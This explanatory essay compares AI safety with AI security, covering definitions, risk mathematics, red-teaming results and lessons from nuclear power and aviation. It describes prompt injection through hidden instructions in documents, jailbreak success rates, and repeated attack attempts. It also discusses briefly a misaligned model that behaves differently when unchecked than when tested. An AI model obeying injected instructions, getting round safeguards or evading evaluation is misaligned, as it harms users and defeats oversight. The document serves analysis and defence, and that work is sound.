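# AI safety and AI security: governing unpredictable systems and malicious actors together

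## What do safety and security mean for an AI system?

AI safety and AI security are overlapping fields that aim to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Safety, in its narrower sense, concerns harm that a system causes without anyone intending it. Security concerns people who deliberately attack, steal or subvert a system. Laws, government institutes and company policies often give the two separate rules and staff, but they do not all draw the boundary in the same place, and some use "safety" for both.

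Suppose a hospital runs an AI assistant that proposes a ranking of emergency patients by urgency, based on symptoms that nurses type in. One night it ranks a woman with a heart attack as non-urgent because the records it learned from contained few women with her symptoms. A month later it makes the same mistake with another patient because an intruder has entered the hospital's network and rewritten the assistant's instructions so that it plays down chest pain. Both patients wait equally long, but the hospital should respond to the two mistakes differently. It needs better data and tests on a wider range of patients to address the first, while for the second it needs to find out how the intruder got in and what else they changed.

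Such an assistant is built around a model, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers called weights. A computer adjusts the weights during training on examples, and nobody can fully predict from them what the model will do with an unusual patient. Developers add safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters and access limits, to stop the model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model ignore its safeguards. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards and doesn't need a jailbreak.

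### Two tests

The obvious way to tell the two nights apart is to ask whether somebody meant harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) bases its definitions on that question. An AI system is safe if it avoids "unintended harmful outcomes" for people, institutions and the environment, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. It is secure if it remains "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", so that it keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability (three terms explained below). Safety on this definition includes both the triage assistant's blind spot and misalignment, where a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend, potentially with catastrophic results.

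Lin and colleagues explain why intent matters with an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To catch accidental damage she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob computes it again at his end. If the numbers differ, noise has corrupted something. Now put an attacker, Eve, on the line. Eve changes the message, computes a fresh checksum to match, and Bob notices nothing. Against Eve, Alice needs a code computed with a secret key that only she and Bob hold. The altered text could be the same in both cases, letter for letter, and the first defence is still useless against the second cause. (Accidents and attackers also call for different ways of estimating risk.)

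*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety from security by what needs protecting. Safety protects the world from the system, such as pedestrians from a self-driving car, readers from toxic or misleading text, and, in the longer run, everyone from AI that has escaped human control. Security protects the system from malicious outsiders, who might plant bad examples in its training data or extract private records from it. The distinction is older than current AI. *Formalized Risk Assessment for Safety and Security* (2017), following earlier work by Axelrod, defines safety as the system not harming the world and security as the world not harming the system. It also associates safety with accidents and security with malice, as Qi and colleagues mostly do. When the two tests are stated together, it is easy to miss that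 what needs protecting and whether the harm is malicious can lead to different classifications of the same risk.

Jailbreaks show what the protection test adds. Qi and colleagues argue that an attacker who breaks a guardrail has caused a security failure, however useless the chatbot's answer, because the guardrail is a property the system should have. Critics of jailbreak research often object that a chatbot tricked into explaining how to build a bomb gives naive, impractical instructions, so the trick creates no real hazard. Qi and colleagues reply that studying the failure early prepares developers for models whose answers will be dangerous. Their argument rested partly on a prediction about future models in 2024, and that prediction has held up well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they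 released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

On the protection test, the hospital's second night starts as a security failure and ends as a safety failure, because an intruder compromises the system, which then behaves abnormally and harms a patient. Qi and colleagues describe this chain and conclude that security is often a precondition of safety. Lin and colleagues also call the crash of a hijacked self-driving car a "safety failure", although their own definition limits safety to unintended harm. This suggests that definitions based on intent are hard to apply consistently when an attack injures someone.

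### Crossing the tests

The two tests are independent, so they produce four kinds of case.

| | Harm falls on the outside world | Harm falls on the AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Nobody intends harm** | The triage assistant underrates heart attacks in women. Both tests: safety. | An engineer's faulty update corrupts the assistant's weights. Intent test: safety. Protection test: security. |
| **Somebody intends harm** | A fraudster uses a working chatbot to write letters that trick pensioners. Intent test: security. Protection test: safety. | A thief copies the assistant's weights. Both tests: security. |

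The most important disagreement is over misuse of an intact system, at the bottom left. The fraudster has stolen no password and defeated no safeguard, and the chatbot writes a persuasive letter as it would for any customer. The intent to harm suggests security, but the victims are outside the system and the system itself is unharmed, which suggests safety. Lin and colleagues' wording supports both readings. Their formal definition of security requires an attack on the system's data, algorithms or operations, which the fraudster does not make, yet elsewhere they list deliberate misuse among the security threats. If the fraudster has to jailbreak the chatbot first, the guardrail is also attacked, and the case becomes a security matter on either test. How plain misuse is classified affects who has to deal with it. Calling it "misuse" is safer than relying on readers to take "safety" or "security"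 in the intended sense.

The faulty update at the top right gets less attention. Read literally, neither pair of definitions covers it, because Lin and colleagues' definition of safety requires harm to people, environments or institutions, and Qi and colleagues' definition of security requires a malicious actor. Some engineers define security in a way that does cover it. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security* (Karanikas, 2018) cites the engineering company ABB, which counts interference with a system's proper operation as a security problem whatever the motive.

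The idea of crossing the two distinctions comes from industrial engineering. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) reviewed existing definitions of safety and security, then built the earlier grid. SEMA stands for system, environment, malicious and accidental. They used the grid to compare definitions from three sectors (the power grid, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks) and found inconsistencies and overlaps. They wanted engineers from different sectors to understand what their colleagues meant before a misunderstanding affected a design. According to Bieder and Pettersen Gould in *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, the SEMA framework also allows for a system that harms itself, which the four cells above leave out.

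Karanikas raises two objections to the grid that also apply to AI. Malicious people can be inside the system, as when two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her in 1984, and accidents can start outside it, as at Fukushima. Both objections depend on where the system's boundary is drawn, which is rarely obvious for an AI product. A nurse who enters false symptoms into a hospital's assistant out of spite is an insider if the system includes the nurses who enter its data, but an outside attacker if it includes only the software.

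Intent is also ambiguous. Karanikas observes that many accidents begin with a deliberate act that proved wrong in hindsight, so the test should be whether the person intended the outcome. If a nurse exaggerates one patient's symptoms to the assistant to get him seen sooner, and the next patient deteriorates in the corridor, Karanikas's criterion makes this a safety event because the nurse did not intend the harm. Official investigations do not always follow this criterion. Investigators handled the Germanwings crash as a safety event, although the co-pilot caused it deliberately. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that people who feed a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement fall into a grey area. They mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed in this way in 2016.

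### What an attacker can damage

Security specialists usually divide the protection of a system into three properties, which *Résilience intégrée de la sécurité et de la sûreté des systèmes* (Ruault, Kolski and colleagues, 2016) defines. Confidentiality means that nobody can access information without permission. Integrity means that nobody can improperly change information or how the system processes it. Availability means that people with permission can always access both the information and the processing.

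Confidentiality, integrity and availability all apply to the triage assistant. Coaxing patient records out of it breaches confidentiality, and so does copying its weights. The intruder who rewrote its instructions breached integrity. An attacker could do the same damage more quietly by slipping false cases into the training data months earlier, or by finding a wording of symptoms that reliably causes the model to make mistakes. A flood of junk requests attacks availability if it leaves the nurses with no ranking at all. Jailbreaks breach integrity if one accepts Qi and colleagues' view that a guardrail is part of what the system is supposed to be.

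In its definition of AI security, the networking company Cisco (2025) adds accountability to these three properties. Zhao (2026) points out in *Not All Anquan Is the Same* that accountability already appears in ISO/IEC 27000, the international standard on information security, as a property that may belong with the other three.

Accidents can destroy these properties too. A burst pipe in the server room ends availability just as the junk requests do. Lin and colleagues say a security problem requires three elements: an asset, which is something of value; an adversary who wants to harm or exploit it; and a vulnerability the adversary can use. Suppose the assistant also reads referral letters. The asset is a correct ranking, and the adversary is an extortionist who wants to show the hospital what he can do. The vulnerability is that the model cannot reliably distinguish a doctor's letter from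 an instruction hidden inside one. Hiding such an instruction is known as prompt injection. If the extortionist gives up, the vulnerability remains, and a clumsily worded but honest letter may trigger it. The same flaw can therefore be both a safety problem and a security problem, and fixing it may help with both. Lin and colleagues give a similar example of a model that accepts its input too readily, which lets attackers make it take unauthorised actions.

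### How usage diverged

Early work on AI safety, from the mid-2000s, dealt mostly with hypothetical machines far more capable than people and how to keep them beneficial, as Lin and colleagues recount. It had little to do with criminals. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, turned to the machine-learning systems of the day and framed the subject around accidents: harmful side effects, dangerous experiments by a system that is still learning, and the difficulty of supervising a system whose work people cannot fully check. The paper acknowledged security as a separate, closely related field.

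Other researchers soon ignored that distinction. Qi and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues that treats many security problems as part of safety, and a security writer who treats safety as part of security. American research funders kept the two apart. A National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems expressly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme on defending AI against such attacks. Qi and colleagues warn that the inconsistent usage could lead to gaps in the law. In their hypothetical example, academics call for "AI safety" rules and mean to include attacks without saying so, policymakers who know the narrower meaning write rules about accidents, and nobody notices the omission. They do not name a law where this happened.

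International bodies have mostly settled on the broad meaning of safety. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, included preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" in its definition of safety, as quoted by Lin and colleagues. It defined security much more narrowly, as resilience to "technical interference" such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. The 2026 edition also treats misuse as a safety risk. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, which includes fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions; and systemic risks, such as disruption of labour markets. Similarly, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a Chinese-led report published in November 2026, puts misuse and crime among the three most pressing concerns (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026). Cisco broadens the term in a different way, defining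 AI safety as ethical, reliable, fair and transparent behaviour in line with human values.

"AI security" has at least four current meanings. Lin and colleagues use it to mean defending AI systems against manipulation and theft. People also use it for AI that finds flaws in other software, whether to repair or exploit them. In discussions of rivalry between states, it often means stopping a foreign government from stealing a leading developer's weights. It can also mean national security. Zhao notes that when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it put national security and criminal misuse at the centre of the institute's mission. These goals are separate, so a developer could guard its weights perfectly and still sell the hospital an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a referral letter.

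### One word for both

Many languages have a single word that can mean either safety or security. Spiekermann lists *Sicherheit* in German, *seguridad* in Spanish, *segurança* in Portuguese and *säkerhet* in Swedish. Russian has *bezopasnost*, and Chinese has *anquan*.

Zhao, who works on cybersecurity at Wuhan University, thinks that using the single word *anquan* for both safety and security does practical damage. China's Cybersecurity Law and its standard for the functional safety of cars both have *anquan* in their titles. Zhao says Chinese engineers know the difference but have to work out from context each time which one is meant, because requirement forms, review checklists and standards indexes have no separate place to record it. Zhao's example is an automated car whose makers argue that they have a remedy for every dangerous situation they identified. An attacker who gets past the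 signature check on software updates could install an update that changes a threshold in the car's perception system, and the makers' argument would no longer hold. If the review papers call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask only whether the list of dangerous situations is complete, and never ask for a threat model, which states who might cause harm, with what abilities and by what route.

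Zhao therefore proposes *anbao*, a word already used in Chinese diplomacy for the protection of people and institutions, as the technical term for security, reserving *anquan* for safety. Existing laws and standards would keep their names, and the new word would spread through papers, textbooks and project documents. Zhao considers entrenched usage the strongest objection, but answers that the same entrenchment makes the ambiguity harmful. To the complaint that *anbao* does not sound like a computing term, Zhao replies that "firewall" was once a building term. Zhao argues for everyday harm from constructed examples like the car and does not count reviews that actually went wrong, so the size of the problem is unknown.

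A second word would let an engineer write the difference down, but it would not settle the boundary between safety and security, since English already has both words. French also has two. Ruault and colleagues reserve *sûreté* for accidents and *sécurité* for malice, yet in the same article they explain that protection against accidents serves the *sécurité* of people and property.

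## Which is harder to predict, a faulty system or a hostile person?

Qi and colleagues argue that attacks are harder to predict than accidents. Once somebody has identified a type of accident, they write, its risk stays fairly stable, and a large enough dataset gives a reasonable estimate of how often it will happen. Attackers keep changing their methods, so past attacks are a poor guide to the next one. People often say nearly the opposite, that AI systems are unpredictable and criminals are not, because nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will respond to an odd request, whereas a thief can be expected to go after money. Lin and colleagues come close to this view when they describe safety as avoiding harm even in "complex, dynamic, and unpredictable non-adversarial environments", though they call the environment unpredictable, not the system.

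Both views can be right because they concern different things. Suppose an extortionist wants to disrupt the hospital's triage assistant. His motive is easy to guess, and so is his target, because he will pick something the hospital cannot do without for a day. His method is harder to guess, since he will choose it after looking at the defences. It is also hard to guess how often such attacks will happen. The hospital might see none for two years and then forty in a week after somebody publishes a trick that works.

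The assistant's tendency to miss heart attacks in women has no motive behind it. Until a doctor notices it, nobody can easily foresee which patients it will affect or what inside the model causes it, and to that extent the common claim holds. But once the hospital has counted the cases, next month's number will probably be close to this month's. The common claim is about motives and hidden mechanisms, while Qi and colleagues discuss rates and methods. The hospital needs to know rates and methods to decide what to fix, and it can know that an extortionist wants money without knowing how he will get in.

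### Average loss and greatest loss

Qi and colleagues connect the contrast to two different mathematical problems. Let s stand for the system's settings, including its weights and safeguards, and x for an input. L(s, x) is the loss, a number for how bad the outcome is when a system with settings s receives input x. Finally, p(x) is the probability that a request in ordinary use will be x. A developer who wants fewer accidents looks for the settings with the lowest expected loss:

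Choose s to minimise Σ p(x) · L(s, x), summed over all inputs x.

The sum is the average loss per request, and each input counts in proportion to how often it comes up. A developer who wants to resist attack has another problem to solve:

Choose s to minimise max L(s, x), taken over all inputs x in A.

Here A is the set of inputs the attacker can send, and "max" selects the most damaging one. The probability p(x) no longer appears because the attacker chooses the input, regardless of how rare it is in ordinary use. Mathematicians call this a minimax problem.

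Suppose one request in a million happens to contain a wording that makes the assistant put a dying patient at the bottom of the list. If that outcome has a loss of 100 and every other outcome has a loss of 0, the expected loss per request is 100 divided by a million, or 0.0001, and the greatest loss is 100. If the hospital persuades its nurses to avoid the wording half the time, the expected loss halves but the greatest loss stays at 100. Qi and colleagues similarly argue that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time for an attacker who controls the conditions that lead to it.

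Worst-case reasoning still involves a guess, made in the threat model, about what the set A contains. A hospital may assume that only its nurses can send text to the assistant, and then connect the assistant to a mailbox that receives referral letters. From then on, A includes anything a stranger can put in a letter, and the earlier answer no longer applies.

### Ten thousand clean tests

Suppose the assistant's supplier draws 10,000 requests at random from real use, runs them all and finds no failure. Call the true failure rate r. If r is the same for every test and the tests are independent, the probability that n of them all pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on r is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

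(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so r is about 3/n. For 10,000 tests the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure.

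Suppose hospitals across a country send the same assistant two million requests a day. The expected number of failures is the number of requests multiplied by the failure rate, a formula that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies to language models. Two million times 0.0003 is 600, so the supplier's clean record is compatible with about 600 failures a day, though the real number may be much lower, or zero. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which studies how many approved actions an AI agent should complete before it may act alone, explains that the bound is the largest failure rate the clean trials cannot rule out, and warns against the common mistake of reading it as the probability that the next action will fail.

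Lowering the bound takes a lot of testing. The supplier would need six million tests without a failure to get it down to one failure a day. For a failure rate of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the requirement at roughly three billion failure-free runs.

The calculation also depends on where the tests came from. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that suppliers' existing collections of test cases often do not match the mix of conditions in which people will use the system. Ten thousand textbook cases would not support the bound, and 10,000 real cases would not support it either if the testers overlooked failures. If the assistant ranked a patient too low and the patient recovered anyway, the hospital's records may never show a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical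 treatments, tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm when a trial reports none.

None of this covers the extortionist, because the bound is correct only for requests drawn from ordinary use, and his are not. The one-in-a-million wording has about a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000 random requests, so the supplier will almost certainly miss it. It will appear about twice a day in ordinary traffic, but an attacker who finds it can send it 2,000 times in a morning.

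Repetition also helps him when an input works only some of the time, which is common because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether instructions hidden in data could make an AI agent carry out five harmful tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times.

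### Why a better checksum does not stop Eve

Lin and colleagues' example of Alice's message shows the same problem in a checksum, a tool whose workings are fully understood. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a randomly scrambled message will match about once in 4.3 billion times, and Bob could watch a noisy line for years without seeing one get through. But Eve can compute a matching checksum herself, so her forged message gets through on the first attempt.

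The keyed alternative, a message authentication code, stops Eve because without the key she can do little better than guess the right number. Lengthening the checksum from 32 to 64 bits would let random noise through about four billion times less often, but it would not slow Eve down. Similarly, a developer can make an AI safeguard much more reliable against ordinary mistakes without making it any harder to attack.

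Language models do not yet have a good equivalent of the key. CAISI explains that an agent built on a language model generally receives its developer's trusted instructions and outside data as one combined input, so the agent can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

A supplier who says that its assistant "passed 10,000 tests" might be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

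| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant seldom makes harmful mistakes in ordinary use. | Tests on a random sample of real requests; incident reports, with the number of requests they came from | A list of attacks it resisted |
| The assistant resists attacks already in circulation. | Tests with a fixed set of known attacks | A low accident rate |
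| The assistant would hold out against somebody determined to break it. | Adaptive red-teaming, with the testers' time, budget and access stated | Resistance to known attacks |

In adaptive red-teaming, testers study how a safeguard responds and change their approach accordingly, as a real attacker would. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used this method in *The Attacker Moves Second* to break 12 defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

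CAISI found a similar gap in a single product. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. Red-teamers then developed attacks for that model using some of the agent's tasks, and tested the attacks on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces they weren't designed for.

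That model is now old, but newer ones have not closed the gap entirely. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, and about one attempt in 200 worked against the most resistant one. If accidents happened at that rate, the hospital could estimate how many mistakes to expect, but an attacker can discard the failures and keep using the attempt that worked.

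Random testing that finds no failures gives an upper bound on the accident rate, whereas red-teaming gives a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do, since someone more skilled may do more. Red-teamers who find a way in have shown that it exists, but if they find none, they can conclude only that they did not get in with the time and money they had.

For that reason, some testers report how much effort an attack takes, whereas an accident investigator would report how often a failure occurs. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for every frontier system it tested, but that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI (2026) estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber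 attacks. The costs differed by a factor of more than 100. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many requests, below an estimated $14,000. A decision-maker can compare such a figure with what an attacker stands to gain, but one published discovery could bring the cost close to zero.

Qi and colleagues recommend judging a safeguard separately with and without an adversary. A filter that any determined person can get round may still prevent a great deal of accidental harm, so it would be a mistake to scrap it because somebody broke it, or to call it secure because it works on most days.

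### The same requests, plain and disguised

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) made both measurements in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. MLCommons is a consortium that develops shared tests for AI. The researchers sent 264 hazardous requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, to eight systems whose weights anyone can download. They sent each request in plain words and in versions altered by known jailbreak techniques. A group of language models judged every answer by the same rules. The results below cover 11 attacks and exclude a twelfth that the judges could not assess properly.

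| Type of request | Unsafe answers, plain wording | Unsafe answers, under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| All 11 types | 11.08% | 18.65% |

Attacks raised the overall rate of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points, but the rise varied by topic. When requests were worded plainly, the systems were about 13 times as likely to give an unsafe answer about sexual content as about violent crime. Under attack, the two rates were almost equal. Anyone who used the plain results to decide which safeguards to trust would have put the most trust in those that deteriorated most. Maple and colleagues explain that attacks can reduce refusals most where systems refuse most reliably to begin with.

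The three smaller systems got worse by about 21 points on average, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than in plain wording. In an earlier version of the benchmark, MLCommons had found that all 39 models it tested did worse under attack than in the ordinary safety test. The three larger systems that did better under attack may have recognised the attacks, failed to understand the altered requests, or given answers that the judges failed to decode. The study's results do not show which explanation is right.

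The percentages are unreliable. When the researchers compared the judges with human reviewers on a separate set of 859 answers, the judges passed 16.4% of the hazardous answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. The second error rate must have been lower in the main study, by an unknown amount, because judges who flagged 37.9% of safe answers would have reported at least that share of all answers as unsafe, which is more than they did.

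The 11.08% figure is not the accident rate a hospital would see in everyday traffic, because the plain requests were all hazardous and the researchers kept only those that at least two of 12 systems had answered unsafely in a trial. The 18.65% figure is an average over all the attacks, which were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker would use whichever worked best and adapt it. The study is good evidence that performance on plain requests does not predict performance under attack, but weak evidence about how bad a determined attack could be.

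### Where the contrast weakens

Accidents are not always as regular as Qi and colleagues' argument requires, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that rare, unforeseen ones still occur. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small models without any jailbreak. When the researchers took one answer per question, with the model choosing the most likely word at each step, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per question with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. Innocent rewording could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a rate measured on one phrasing may be badly wrong for another.

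Angell and colleagues offer a partial remedy, importance sampling. They adjust a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more readily, collect answers from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original would produce it divided by the probability that the copy would. The weighted average estimates the original's failure rate with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

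Accident rates also change when the conditions of use do, so last year's statistics can become as useless as a list of last year's attacks even if nobody has acted in bad faith. If the hospital opens a children's ward, the assistant starts to receive symptoms that were not in the supplier's sample. The bound of 3/10,000 then no longer applies, and the supplier has to draw a new sample.

Crime can be fairly predictable in aggregate. A bank can budget for a year of fraud without knowing which customers will be targeted. Many people who misuse AI are probably predictable in the same way, trying a method they have copied and giving up if it fails. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) simulated such people by having a model write large numbers of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They estimated the probability that each request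 would produce a harmful answer, and the highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of requests grew. From 900 requests they could forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method relies on later requests resembling the tested ones, which stops being true once people adapt to the safeguard.

Even inventive attackers are partly predictable. In CAISI's competition, some families of attacks worked on many models. Attacks that worked on a robust model were especially likely to work on a weaker one, though the reverse was seldom true. A supplier whose model is less robust than the leading ones can therefore learn a good deal about its vulnerabilities from the attacks that have already worked on those models.

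A model that behaves differently when it is being tested is the hardest case for the contrast between faulty systems and hostile people. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that an operator who approves each of an agent's actions learns its failure rate under review, but needs to know the rate without review. Ten clean approvals are weak evidence in any case, since they cannot rule out a failure rate of 26%. Ten thousand would be no better if the agent acted differently when unchecked, because they would not be a sample of how it normally behaves. A misaligned model like this is a safety problem by origin, because no person intended the harm. But its testers would need the methods used against an opponent, looking for the worst it could do and varying their tests so that it could not easily recognise them.

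## What have nuclear power, aviation and medical devices learned from separating accidents and attacks?

Nuclear plants, airliners and medical devices all had detailed rules against accidents before they had comparable rules against attacks. Different specialists often wrote the rules against attacks, sometimes in a hurry. The industries then faced harms that neither set of rules covered, or that one set made worse.

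### Nuclear power

Countries govern nuclear accidents and attacks through different treaties. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 covers accidents at civil power plants. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material of 1980, with its 2005 amendment, covers theft and sabotage. The International Atomic Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body linked to the United Nations, publishes one series of guidance on safety, which it describes as preventing accidental exposure to radiation, and another on security, which it describes as preventing malicious use of radioactive material. It leaves responsibility for both with each country's authorities.

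Security is also the younger field. According to the IAEA's *Managing the Interface between Safety and Security for Normal Commercial Shipments*, safety rules for transporting radioactive material go back more than six decades, while the security rules are more recent, and the people who wrote each set typically worked independently of each other. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, writes that terrorist attacks on nuclear power plants became a recognised threat only after September 2001.

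Safety and security staff who work separately can easily undo each other's measures. A fire officer wants workers to be able to leave a reactor building by the nearest door, while a guard wants few doors, all locked. The IAEA therefore advises countries to design safety and security together. It gathered their experience at a meeting in Vienna in 2018 and published it in 2021 as *The Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface*. The meeting produced no standard solution. Laercio Vinhas, who chaired the IAEA's advisory group on security, said that countries shared the goal but pursued it differently, depending on their facilities and laws (World Nuclear News, *INSAG highlights links between safety and security*).

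The most damaging gap between safety and security may have been the one before the Fukushima disaster. In 2002 the American nuclear regulator, concerned that terrorists might fly an airliner into a plant, ordered operators to have a way of cooling the reactor core and spent fuel even after losing large areas of the plant to fire or explosion. It issued this as a security order, and later briefed its Japanese counterpart on it. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament's commission of inquiry concluded in 2012 that the accident might have been preventable if the Japanese regulator had passed the American measures on to the plant's owner and the owner had adopted them.

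Secrecy makes it harder for such measures to spread. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Qi and colleagues cite, studied how the United States decided whether to share nuclear techniques with other countries. He found that safety techniques were often easier to share, because explaining a security technique could expose weaknesses in America's own systems. Officials therefore had to specify exactly which techniques were for safety and which were for security, and make sure the distinction was not lost in translation. The Fukushima case suggests that this distinction has a drawback, because a useful precaution against accidents may reach fewer people if it is labelled a security measure.

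### Aviation and the cockpit door

Aviation safety consists largely of standards for aircraft and procedures for flying them, while aviation security covers measures such as passenger screening and air marshals. In the United States the two have had separate agencies since late 2001. The reinforced cockpit door belongs to both fields, since it is a security measure that pilots must work with on every flight.

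After hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September 2001, American officials, pilots and aircraft designers formed a rapid response team, which called for stronger cockpit doors. According to BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the official French report on the Germanwings crash, the team considered the safety risks of such a door and judged them small compared with the danger of another hijacking. International rules soon required a door that could withstand small-arms fire, grenade shrapnel and forced entry.

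The designers did provide for a pilot who collapsed while alone. On the Airbus A320 that Germanwings flew, a crew member outside the cockpit could type an emergency code into a keypad. A buzzer then sounded in the cockpit for 15 seconds, and if nobody inside responded, the door unlocked for five seconds. A pilot who suspected a hijacker was at the keypad could move a switch to LOCK, which cancelled the request and disabled the keypad for five minutes. The pilot could repeat this indefinitely. The system dealt with unconscious pilots and intruders, but it gave a conscious pilot who meant harm complete control of the door.

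On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit while the aircraft was cruising from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. Within half a minute, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. He kept the door locked. The voice recorder picked up the keypad buzzer, four interphone calls, knocking, and then violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit a mountainside less than 11 minutes after the captain left, killing all 150 people on board.

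BEA concluded that the people who wrote the door rules had assumed the threat would come from outside and had not fully considered one from inside. Investigators already suspected that pilots had deliberately crashed a SilkAir flight in 1997 and an EgyptAir flight in 1999, killing 321 people in total. In November 2013, with the new doors in service, a LAM Mozambique aircraft crashed in Namibia after the co-pilot went to the toilet and the captain, alone in the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend to the ground. The recorder on that flight also picked up repeated knocking.

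Aviation medicine's "1% rule" also does not account for deliberate acts. It tolerates up to a 1% chance per year that a pilot will become incapacitated, on the assumption that a second pilot can take over. This doesn't work if the second pilot is locked out or the first is fighting for the controls. BEA suggested a target of 0.01% for mental disorders that might lead a pilot to endanger the aircraft deliberately, but admitted that this might be hard to reach.

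BEA also considered letting pilots open the cockpit door from outside with a fingerprint or a key, or moving the door back so that the protected area included a lavatory. It recommended none of these changes, because each either weakened security or added cost with little security benefit, and it still considered hijacking the greater danger. "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides," it wrote. A fingerprint lock might have let in the captain of a JetBlue flight in 2012, who became incoherent, left the cockpit and then tried to enter his code to get back in before passengers restrained him. BEA's eleven recommendations dealt instead with matters such as pilots' mental health, loss of income and medical confidentiality.

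The investigation itself handled the boundary between accident and attack more smoothly. BEA investigates to improve safety and does not assign blame. Once the voice recorder indicated a deliberate act, European law and an agreement made with the French justice ministry six months earlier required BEA to give the relevant evidence to the judicial authorities at once. BEA continued its own inquiry, as both the law and the agreement allowed.

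Three days after the crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended keeping at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, so that a flight attendant, for example, would step in when a pilot left. In July 2016 it relaxed this and let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments. German airlines abandoned the rule in April 2017. Their industry association said that it "does not increase security" and created other risks, according to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that one of those risks was the "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door".

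On 18 May 2026, EASA went back to recommending two people in the cockpit (*Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*, 2026). This isn't a requirement, and airlines may do otherwise if they can show that their arrangements are equally safe. EASA points to experience in the United States, China and Japan, where the rule is mandatory, and at European airlines that adopted it voluntarily. It finds no sign there of new risks that outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out. In 2015 EASA was responding to a deliberate crash, but the new advice is mainly meant to protect a flight if the only pilot in the cockpit collapses.

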